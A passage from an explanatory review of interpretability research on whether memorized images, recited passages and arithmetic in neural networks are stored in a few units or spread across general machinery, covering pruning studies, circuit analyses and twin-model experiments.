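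All five of them later co-wrote the paper that challenged the result, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pruned the model with NeMo or Wanda, a method that selects individual weights in the fully connected layers, and then searched for other inputs that would bring the images back. The model receives a prompt as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers adjusted these numbers for 50 steps to make the model reproduce a given image, and they counted the image as still memorized if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it.

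| Model and images | Reproduced from the original prompt | Reproduced from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized images, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorized images, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control for the possibility that the search itself supplies the image, since an embedding might make the model draw anything if it is adjusted enough. Fifty steps were not enough to reproduce images that the model had not memorized, and doing so reliably took over 500. For images supposedly pruned with NeMo, a single step brought back 73%. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results.

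The triggers were also diverse. For one memorized image, Kowalczuk and colleagues started from 100 random embeddings, and all 100 led to a copy without converging on a common region. The activations they caused differed from each other about as much as those for prompts of different images. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different triggers of the same image. The overlap, meaning the weights selected for both triggers as a share of those selected for either, was below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda and about 0.6 for NeMo in the first layer, where NeMo selects most of its weights. The two methods also differed in which layers they selected weights from, since NeMo selected none in three of the seven layers it examined and Wanda selected some in every layer.

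Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local. Their results show that the images were not held only in the pruned weights, but are less conclusive on whether some other small set of weights holds them. Both pruning methods choose weights by their activity on a particular input, so they may find the routes to a memory and miss the weights that store it. A small set of weights could still store the memory even if many routes lead to it.

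Some further evidence suggests that memorized images are spread widely across the weights. Retraining all the weights on adjusted embeddings cut the share of recoverable images to 2% without harming image quality, whereas a method that trains only small add-on matrices failed. But the success of retraining the whole model doesn't prove that every smaller change would fail.

### Passages that a language model recites

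Verbatim memorization is the exact reproduction of a long passage of training text. A researcher who claims to have found the neurons responsible for a passage usually can't check the claim, because nobody knows where the model stores it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) addresses this problem with two benchmarks, one with planted memories and one with natural ones.

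The planted memories were 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, the researchers picked 0.1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only the value weights of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons. The best method learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still recites the text. When allowed to name 0.5% of the neurons, it found between 68% and 94% of the trained neurons, depending on the model, while random guessing would have found 0.5% of them.

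So the methods can find a memory that is confined to few neurons. For the natural benchmark, where nothing had confined the memory this way, Chang and colleagues collected passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, about 500 for each of two open Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. They removed the neurons identified for one passage and measured the share of its tokens that the model still predicted correctly, and the same share for the other passages.

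In the larger Pythia model, removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest reduced accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 on the others. In GPT2-XL, the drops were 57.1 and 4.8 points. The other passages affected were often related to the target. Removing the neurons for one mailing address harmed other addresses, and similar side effects occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods were imprecise or the models use shared neurons for related passages.

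Half a percent of the neurons in GPT2-XL is a sizeable number, about 1,500, and after their removal the model still predicted over 40% of the passage's tokens correctly. Removing about 300 neurons spread across 47 layers erased more of a passage than removing 300 from a single layer. The only exception was a very early layer, where removing neurons also damaged the other passages.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, needed a much smaller share of the network. They chose 64 memorized passages for each of several Pythia models. Half of the passages appeared more than five times in the training data. They estimated how much each weight's changes in training had lowered the loss on a passage, counting only the changes that the passage itself would cause. They summed these estimates over the 64 passages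 and set the most influential weights to zero, leaving the embeddings unchanged.

In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, zeroing one in every 50,000 eligible weights stopped the model from reciting the passages and raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. This is weaker evidence for a small store than it appears, because the same analysis found that the learning of these passages was spread across the model. It was concentrated in the lower layers and was strongest in the MLP layers, while most of the zeroed weights were in the attention layers.

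The strictness of the test helps explain how so few weights could be enough. A passage counted as memorized only if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all 32 right only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time. Stopping exact recitation therefore requires only a small loss of accuracy per token. Even before Eichin and colleagues removed anything, between 10% and 20% of the passages on an existing list of memorized text failed the test on their computers, probably because of tiny numerical differences.

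They also tried removing attention heads one at a time. When they zeroed a single head in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the model could still recite only six of the passages, and its loss on other text rose by about 0.25. They liken this to a result in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), where retraining one head was enough to suppress memorized text in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. In Pythia models with 1.4 billion or more parameters, they found no single head whose removal had this effect.

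One first-layer head is unlikely to contain the text of dozens of unrelated passages. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the head is part of a mechanism the passages share. For instance, a head that helps the model keep track of earlier words could be necessary for reciting any long text, even if it stores none of the text. In that case, the smallest set of units in these experiments would be the least like a memorized lookup.

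These findings matter for anyone who wants to delete memorized text by removing neurons. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested earlier strategies on language models, including those of Maini et al. and Chang et al. Most of the strategies involved a tradeoff between speed and effectiveness.

### General mechanisms that need few units

Induction heads are the standard example of a general mechanism with very few parts. They continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Kestrel Lane" and later reaches the word "Kestrel" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Lane". The simplest form of the mechanism uses two attention heads. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find the position just after the earlier "Kestrel" and copies the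 token there.

In a small model with only one such pair of heads, removing either head breaks the copying. Counting units would put this mechanism in the same class as the images that NeMo traced to one or two neurons. But the mechanism works for almost any two tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training.

Other general mechanisms discussed above are also compact, such as the five frequencies used for addition modulo 113, the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the roughly 1.5% of neurons per layer that produce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic.

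The number of units also depends on what researchers count as a unit. Each frequency in the addition network is one unit if the units are directions in the weights, but many if they are neurons. In some layers, Maini and colleagues counted a whole channel, which applies the same feature detector across the entire image, as one neuron, while in others they counted a single weight as one neuron. The number also depends on the search procedure. NeMo's first stage selected a median of 26.5 neurons for exactly copied images, and its second stage reduced this to four.

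A high count doesn't settle whether the content is memorized either. If a network stores the same answer in several places, a researcher has to remove every copy to break the behavior, just as she has to remove a name mover head's backups. Breaking a memorized lookup that has many copies could therefore take more removals than breaking an induction head that has no copies.

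## Does serving few inputs mean the content is memorized?

A unit whose removal matters on only a few inputs looks like it stores the answers to those inputs. Arithmetic is a good way to test this inference, because a researcher can list every problem in a range, knows every correct answer, and can see which problems a neuron responds to. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama3-8B neither stores each arithmetic answer separately nor works it out by a rule.

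### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

To find where the answer first appears in the model, Nikankin and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each layer and position to read the answer from the activations. The classifiers were accurate only at the last position, the equals sign, from layer 16 onward. In "226 - 68 =", three attention heads copy the first number, the minus sign and the second number to that position, one head for each. The later MLP layers then turn these three into 158.

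For each arithmetic operation, the researchers patched the neurons in 16 of those layers one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, or 3,200 in total. These neurons suffice for high faithfulness. On average, two operations shared only 54% of the neurons that mattered for either one.

Next, they ran problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and plotted how strongly each neuron activated on each pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns:

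- **Ranges.** One of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain band, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainders.** A number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as when the result is a multiple of 8.
- **Digits.** Certain digits have certain values, as when the result ends in 64.
- **Equal numbers.** Both numbers are the same. In subtraction, one such neuron promotes the answer 0.
- **Small sets of results.** In division, some neurons promote a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

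An algorithm then compared every important neuron with a long list of such patterns. If a pattern fits 4,000 problems, the algorithm takes the 4,000 problems to which the neuron responds most and counts how many fit the pattern. It accepts a match if more than 60% do. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one pattern. The standard is strict for narrow patterns but lenient for wide ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, for example, so a neuron whose response didn't depend on that number's parity would score about 50% on that pattern.

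A match shows what a neuron responds to, but not that it helps produce the answer, so the researchers also ablated the neurons. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most patterns, accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the affected problems, partly because each problem fits several patterns. The researchers then chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose patterns the problem fit lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number with unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

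Pythia-6.9B's public training checkpoints also show how the set of neurons grew. The final neurons took on their patterns gradually between step 23,000 and step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would last until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the pattern neurons' total contribution. The researchers saw no sign that the patterns replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in grokking, where a lookup comes first. But they started at step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, and could have missed an earlier lookup. Pythia-6.9B is also a poor calculator, with only 4% accuracy on subtraction.

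### Neither algorithm nor memorization

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorization. It combines many unrelated rules and isn't fully reliable, so they don't consider it an algorithm. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. They also distinguish it from memorizing individual problems, because the neurons respond to whole classes of problems. Still, they describe each heuristic as memorized, since a neuron links a stored pattern to a stored set of likely answers.

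The four questions about input range, required storage, held-out inputs and training examples give a more definite answer. Of the 45,451 subtraction problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative result, 4,216 have a result from 150 to 180. The neuron for that band can therefore contribute to about 9% of these problems, whereas an entry in a table of answers would serve one. But the neuron affects each answer only slightly, so a researcher who ablated it alone might find that hardly any answers changed. Its measured input range would then be far narrower than the set of problems it helps with.

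The evidence on held-out inputs is indirect. Nikankin and colleagues did not check which problems appeared in the training text, and most pairs of numbers this small probably did. But they compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. If the errors came from missing entries in a memorized table, those problems should have had few matching neurons. The result looks more like imprecise rules, although the difference was small.

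We don't know how much these neurons depend on particular training examples. Their gradual growth is consistent with either memorization or a general mechanism, since a model can also accumulate stored answers gradually.

The patterns suggest that the storage needed would grow with the size of the numbers, but much more slowly than the number of problems. A table of additions with numbers up to 300 has 90,601 entries, and one with numbers up to 600 has 361,201. Covering the results with bands 30 wide takes about 20 bands in the first case and 40 in the second, while the patterns for the last digit stay the same. A bag of heuristics can therefore be a general mechanism with crude parts, as long as it works on problems the model hasn't seen. The classification matters in practice because edits that suppress memorized text can also damage arithmetic.

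Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, do see an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix that circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Removing the helix from a number's representation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole representation. They propose that the models add by combining these circles, much as the small network does for addition modulo 113.

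The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to a position on the period-10 circle would activate on a particular last digit, and the matching algorithm would record this as a digit pattern. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

### A table entry that works in unrelated texts

One learned feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, is much more like an entry in a table. It activates when one of the two numbers being added ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Only 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 have this form.

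The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the 6-and-9 feature and supplies only the last digit, 5. The other estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92", and combining the two results gives 95.

The same feature activates on texts that contain no addition problem. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps predict the final 5. Another is a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement starts at minute 6, the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.

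Interventions confirmed that the feature contributes to the predicted year in the citation. When researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8, because 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the output but changed the prediction through later features that depend on it, so measuring only direct effects would have missed most of its role.

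The model can also use such a result as an intermediate step. Its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but in "(4 + 5) * 3", where the context indicates that a multiplication follows, they also feed into the steps that produce 27.

Whether the 6-and-9 feature is a lookup depends on what counts as an input. If the inputs are pairs of digits, the feature is a memorized lookup, because it stores one entry of a 100-entry addition table and doesn't help with 7 + 8. If the inputs are texts, it is part of a general mechanism, because it helps the model complete citations and tables it has never seen. No single training text is likely to matter much for the feature, and the model wouldn't need a new entry for each new citation.

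So a lookup can be a reusable part of a general mechanism. A researcher who tested the feature only on addition problems would find it matters for 2% of them. If she discovered it on the *Polymer* citation, she might think it stored the year of one volume. Deleting it for either reason could damage tables and citations she never tested.

Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B uses addition in other contexts. The interpretability company Goodfire found that the model works out what month is six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

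### Narrow ranges that come from the test

Researchers usually look for a circuit using prompts for a single task, so they can easily assume that the circuit serves only that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested two properties that a task's circuit should have: consistency, meaning that the same units matter from one example to the next, and specificity, meaning that removing the circuit harms this task more than others.

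They used five models and six tasks, including addition, identifying indirect objects and answering school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. A task's circuit was the set of units selected for at least half of its examples. They did this separately for whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and for individual MLP neurons, estimating effects with two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

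| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers, so a component may serve many inputs only because it is a large part of the network with many functions. Neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, and learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons.

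The 4% figure could come from a mechanism made of many partial rules as well as from a separate stored answer for each example, since both would score low on consistency. In arithmetic, for example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is relevant to about 9% of subtraction problems. It would probably fail to qualify for at least half of the examples, so it would drop out of the task's circuit.

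How specific a neuron looks also depends on the other tasks in the comparison. None of the six tasks involves citations or astronomical tables, so a unit like the 6-and-9 feature could look specific to addition. The choice of method matters too. At the component level, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (1 means identical), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

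Even within a single task, different prompts can produce circuits that look specialized. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. The task is the same whichever tokens it uses. The researchers searched for circuits separately in four bands of tokens, from rare to common in the training text, and in a mixed control condition. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

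The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. The extra connections are weak evidence of stored knowledge about rare tokens, because connections found in only one band also improved copying in the others, and a core shared by most bands was enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits.

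Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. If either of two connections can do the same job, the search keeps one and discards the other, and which one it keeps depends on small differences between the prompts. To detect this, they moved connections found with one set of prompts into circuits for another and checked whether the connections still helped. A researcher could do the same with her ten neurons. If the neurons also help on prompts with a different subject or format, their function is not limited to the 40 original prompts.

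### Do neurons have one main job?

An input range is useful only if we can describe it well enough to predict new cases. For several years, many researchers doubted this was possible for neurons, because a single neuron often responded to apparently unrelated inputs. Many turned to learned features instead. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more orderly than those researchers thought. For instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders.

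In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its strongest activations make it look like a store of facts about one ship, but its weaker ones suggest a broader subject.

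*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, provides more systematic evidence. It used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behavior. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Researchers can use such text to test a neuron on new inputs.

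How selective a neuron looks depends on the text that reaches it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported that neurons in such blocks look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other models, sorting the tokens with a general clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. No one has yet run the same check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

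It also helps to look at what a neuron adds to the output, not just what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

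The two examples suggest that this neuron can supply the same name for several stored facts. A researcher who tested it only on questions about the Bible might conclude that it stores one fact about the Gospels. A neuron with one main job is not necessarily a lookup, because the job may be to recall one fact, to supply a word for many facts, or to carry out one step of a general rule.

### Measuring a unit's input range

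To measure the range of her ten neurons properly, the researcher needs varied text, new cases and a suitable comparison. She could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect broad text.** A random sample has to be large if the relevant cases are rare. If the neurons matter in one passage out of 5,000, a sample of 1,000 passages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 15,000 has a 5% chance. She should add the passages from a much larger collection on which the neurons are most active, in both the positive and the negative direction, and some on which they are only moderately active. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggested several kinds of text that ordinary samples may lack, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself.

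2. **Ablate the neurons and record the size of the effect.** Because backups can hide a contribution, she should record how much the probability of the right answer falls, as well as which answers become wrong, and repeat the test with known backups held at their original activity. She should ablate the neurons both one at a time and as a group.

3. **Predict new cases.** From half of the results, she writes a description of when the neurons matter, and uses the other half to check it. She then invents cases that can't have been in the training text. For the 6-and-9 feature, she could make up a journal, state that its first volume appeared in 1960, and ask for the year of volume 36. If the model answers 1995 but fails once she removes the feature, the feature helps on a held-out input. She should also write similar cases that don't fit the description, such as volume 37, where removing the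 feature should matter less.

4. **Compare with equally active neurons.** Li and Subramani compared their circuits with random sets of the same size and type, but a random neuron may be nearly silent on the test prompts. A better control group consists of neurons in the same layers that are active about as often and as strongly. Suppose removing the ten neurons changes 40 of 10,000 outputs. If most control groups of ten change between 30 and 60, a range this narrow is normal for neurons with that level of activity, and gives no special reason to suspect a lookup. If they change around 500, the ten neurons really are unusually narrow, and the new cases from step 3 can help show whether they store particular answers or apply a rule that few texts need.

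## Memorized output that depends on general machinery

When a language model recites a passage from its training data word for word, the units that produce the recitation don't have to form a separate store of memorized text, even though no rule would produce the passage. Much of an English passage is predictable to any model that writes good English, so the model may need to store only the parts it would otherwise get wrong.

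Suppose a model that has never seen a 50-token passage would predict 20 of the tokens correctly. A model that recites the passage predicts those 20 with its general machinery but has to store information about the other 30. If ablating a unit stops the recitation, the unit may have stored some of that information, or it may have helped predict the 20 tokens that didn't require it.

### Twin models

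Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of models that differed only in whether they had seen certain passages. They took a partly trained Pythia model and continued its training twice on the same data, except that in one run they replaced a few of the texts with new passages, each repeated at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's training data ends. The model from the other run is the control, which shows what the model would have done without the passages.

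The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the exposed model reproduced, so predicting those tokens required no memory of the passage. The sample included passages with shuffled tokens, where knowing English helps little, so the share is probably higher for ordinary prose.

Some apparently memorized passages need little or no memory of their own. Among the texts that Pythia-6.9B could recite, 6% were so rare in the training data that the model might have learned them from a single reading. Huang and colleagues sorted these by hand:

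| Type | Share | What the text was like |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | boilerplate whose variable parts the prompt usually supplies |
| Variation | 21% | a near-copy of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | a repeating or counting sequence |
| Composition | 8% | common patterns combined by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

In each case, either the training data contained near-copies that an exact search had missed, or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the text could already produce it. The researchers also inserted new passages into training exactly once. At best, Pythia-6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. They used batches of 128 texts, while Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, which would dilute the effect of a single passage further.

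Better models also memorized more. When Huang and colleagues started from a later checkpoint, the model recited longer stretches after the same number of repetitions. In nearly every comparison, it recited more of ordinary passages than of shuffled ones. If the model stored text independently of its language ability, it should recall both about equally well.

To test the machinery itself, the researchers gave both twins the same prompt, patched activity from the exposed model into the control, and checked whether the control then produced the memorized continuation. Patching the output of the last layer produced the right next token in 85% of cases, so the control could use its twin's activity. But patching at any one layer almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row. The activity on the prompt therefore did not contain the whole passage in a form the control could decode.

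To find out which layers had learned something specific to the passages, they patched around each MLP layer in three ways. The first patch left the layer's own input unchanged. The second also gave the control's layer the input from the exposed model, and the third replaced the layer's output with the exposed model's output. They then computed

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

where each p is the share of cases in which the control produced the memorized next token: p_none with the first patch, p_in with the second and p_out with the third. For example, if the shares are 10%, 40% and 60%, then R = 30/50 = 0.6. The control's layer, which never learned the passage, would then achieve 60% of the effect of the exposed model's layer. The researchers did the same for attention.

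R was above 0.5 in most layers. It was only about 0.3 for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, which probably hold more of the passage-specific information. The input from the exposed model may already contain information that earlier layers retrieved, so a high R does not mean that the model stored nothing. This pattern would arise if a few lower layers add most of the stored content and later layers process it much as they process any text. It also fits the finding by Eichin and colleagues that models learn memorized passages mainly in the lower layers.

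In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze all the attention weights before inserting the passages. With frequent repetition, the model still learned to recite about 40 tokens on average, 80% as many as when all its weights could change. With a fifth as many repetitions, it could not memorize a passage this way. So attention patterns learned from other text can be enough for recitation, but the MLP layers then need more repetitions to learn the passage.

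The researchers also tested what the memorized tokens depended on by replacing the activity at each position of the prompt with activity from random text and checking which later tokens changed. Some did not depend on the prompt. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended instead on the opening one. Tokens that did depend on the prompt often did so through middle-layer activity, which represents meaning more than exact wording.

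This may be why reworded prompts can trigger a recitation. Pythia-6.9B completes the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" even when the prompt has "the Dursley family" or Oak Street in place of the original wording. But replacing "proud" with "glad" makes the model write something else. Most of the detailed measurements come from a 160-million-parameter model, although the dependence on the prompt looked similar in Pythia-6.9B.

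### Wrong answers built on right ones

It is not very surprising that general machinery helps with prose, which is partly predictable. A wrong answer to an addition problem is a harder test, because the general mechanism then produces a competing answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks with some wrong answers:

- **Four-digit addition.** The model learned 40,000 sums, 5% of them with a random answer that was wrong in every digit. One such example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.
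- **Two-hop relations.** The model read that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It then learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" For a small share of the questions, the researchers replaced the answer with a random person.

Both models ended up reproducing nearly all the wrong answers while answering new questions correctly. The addition model learned the rule before it memorized the wrong answers, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the problems with corrupted labels, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the memorized ones.

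After the switch, the addition model still computed the correct answer before its last layer. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. At layer 2, the lens gave the correct first digit of the answer for about 50% of the corrupted problems and the memorized first digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly. In the two-hop model, a simple classifier identified the correct person from layer 5 for over 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance.

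The correct result could still be a by-product that the memorized answer doesn't need. To check this, the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the two-hop model's residual stream. This made the memorized answers considerably less likely, which shouldn't have happened if the model had stored them under the wording of the question alone. The model was therefore partly using the correct mentor to retrieve the memorized, incorrect crush. The removal did more damage to correct answers on new questions.

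The circuit for correct answers was also often entirely contained in the circuit for memorized ones. This is weaker evidence for addition than for two-hop relations, because the memorizing circuit for addition included so many of the model's connections that it would have contained most other circuits.

For addition, Du and colleagues also found changes in individual neurons. Before the model memorized anything, many neurons responded to simple patterns, like the range neurons in Llama3-8B. One was strongly active when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, this neuron's activity on that problem had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, even though the true sum, 7564, is within its range. Its overall pattern was noisier but still recognizable. They call this an "outlier heuristic", meaning a general pattern with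 an exception for a memorized case.

They tested the idea by resetting the activity of a layer's neurons to what it was before memorization. In the upper layers, this sharply reduced the model's preference for memorized answers but hardly affected its answers to new problems.

Ordinary ablation could easily miss such an exception. The neuron contributes to the false answer by being almost inactive, so ablating it on that problem would only lower its activity from 0.18 to 0. On other problems with sums in its range, the same ablation would remove a strong signal. A researcher might therefore classify the neuron as purely general, although it also stores part of a memorized answer.

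These were small models with at most 10% wrong answers. Du and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter network with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the addition task. There too, the correct answer appeared in earlier layers and the memorized answer replaced it in later layers. Whether large pretrained models store exceptions in the same way is unknown.

### A local trigger and spread-out storage

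Some parts of a model seem to have a special role in recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr and colleagues compared 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite with about 12,400 that it could not. A larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers for the recited passages than for the others. One attention head in layer 1 stood out in several analyses. It attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency.

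The output also depended on rare words. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, cut the exact recitation by 45 of its 50 tokens. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. If so, the head would supply the lookup key without storing the text. Picking out rare words could be useful for many texts, so the head might be a general mechanism.

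Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used the same model to separate starting a recitation from continuing one. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original. At that point, the next token determines whether the model recites the passage or writes something else. They searched for one circuit that controls this choice and another that keeps a recitation going.

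The starting circuit had 141 connections, 0.4% of the total, and the continuing circuit had only 14. The starting circuit could also control continuation. When the researchers patched it with activity from prompts that had already left the original text, the share of memorized next tokens fell from 97% to 13%. The continuing circuit produced only about 40% of the full effect on the starting task.

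Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit determines when the model recites memorized text, while the text itself is spread across the model. This would reconcile many of the conflicting results. Disabling the trigger would easily stop a recitation, as switching off a few neurons did in Stable Diffusion, but the text would remain in the model and another prompt could still elicit it.

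The evidence for a compact trigger is not strong, however. In one published example, the model can either end a sentence about a South Korean fencer with a period or continue it with "who". A circuit that merely favors periods could affect that choice without involving memory. The size of the starting circuit also depended on how the researchers scored it, ranging from 141 to 3,769 connections when they tried to induce recitation. Both small circuits did badly when they replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from matched prompts. They also did not measure the storage directly. They inferred that it was spread out because earlier work had found that memorized passages are hard to alter.

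Their tests on other kinds of text support the same conclusion. Patching the starting circuit stopped recitations of code, email and web pages about as well as those of Wikipedia, but it was less effective at restoring them. On web pages, patching to stop recitation reduced the share of memorized next tokens from 91% to 5%, while patching to restore it raised the share from 5% to only 47%. Stopping a recitation only requires making some other token more likely, but restoring one requires the right content.

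Few units may carry the trigger, but it is not a fixed string of words, as the altered Harry Potter prompts show. Its position also matters. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models to fill a gap using the text on both sides and found that recitation still depended strongly on the text before the gap.

Researchers can also try to keep the trigger from forming. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict every token of a passage. Neither model showed verbatim memorization of test passages that appeared up to 128 times in training. Earlier research had found that the first tokens in the context trigger recall most strongly, and *Apertus* suggests that the gaps prevent the model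 from linking a long passage to them. But the gaps also change what the model stores, so this result can't separate the effect on the trigger from the effect on storage.

### Recalled and guessed text

Researchers may also disagree about where memorization happens because they have studied different kinds of text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) classify passages that a model can reproduce as either guessed or recalled. A passage is guessed if the prompt largely determines the continuation, for instance because the text repeats itself or counts upward, and recalled otherwise.

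To test whether this division reflects a real difference inside the model, they trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from the attention patterns of three Pythia models. An earlier scheme had divided reproduced passages into frequently repeated texts, templates and everything else. They scored each scheme by the F1 score of its worst class, where 100 means the network makes no mistakes. The earlier scheme scored 64.7 and the new one 89.0. The new scheme has fewer classes, which makes them easier to tell apart, but after a correction for chance the scores are still about 53 and 84.

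The lower layers mattered most for classifying guessed text, and attention in those layers linked the continuation directly to similar text in the prompt. The upper layers mattered most for recalled text, where attention linked each token to the few just before it. Dentan and colleagues interpret these short links as the general language ability that fills the gaps between stored tokens, as Huang and colleagues had proposed.

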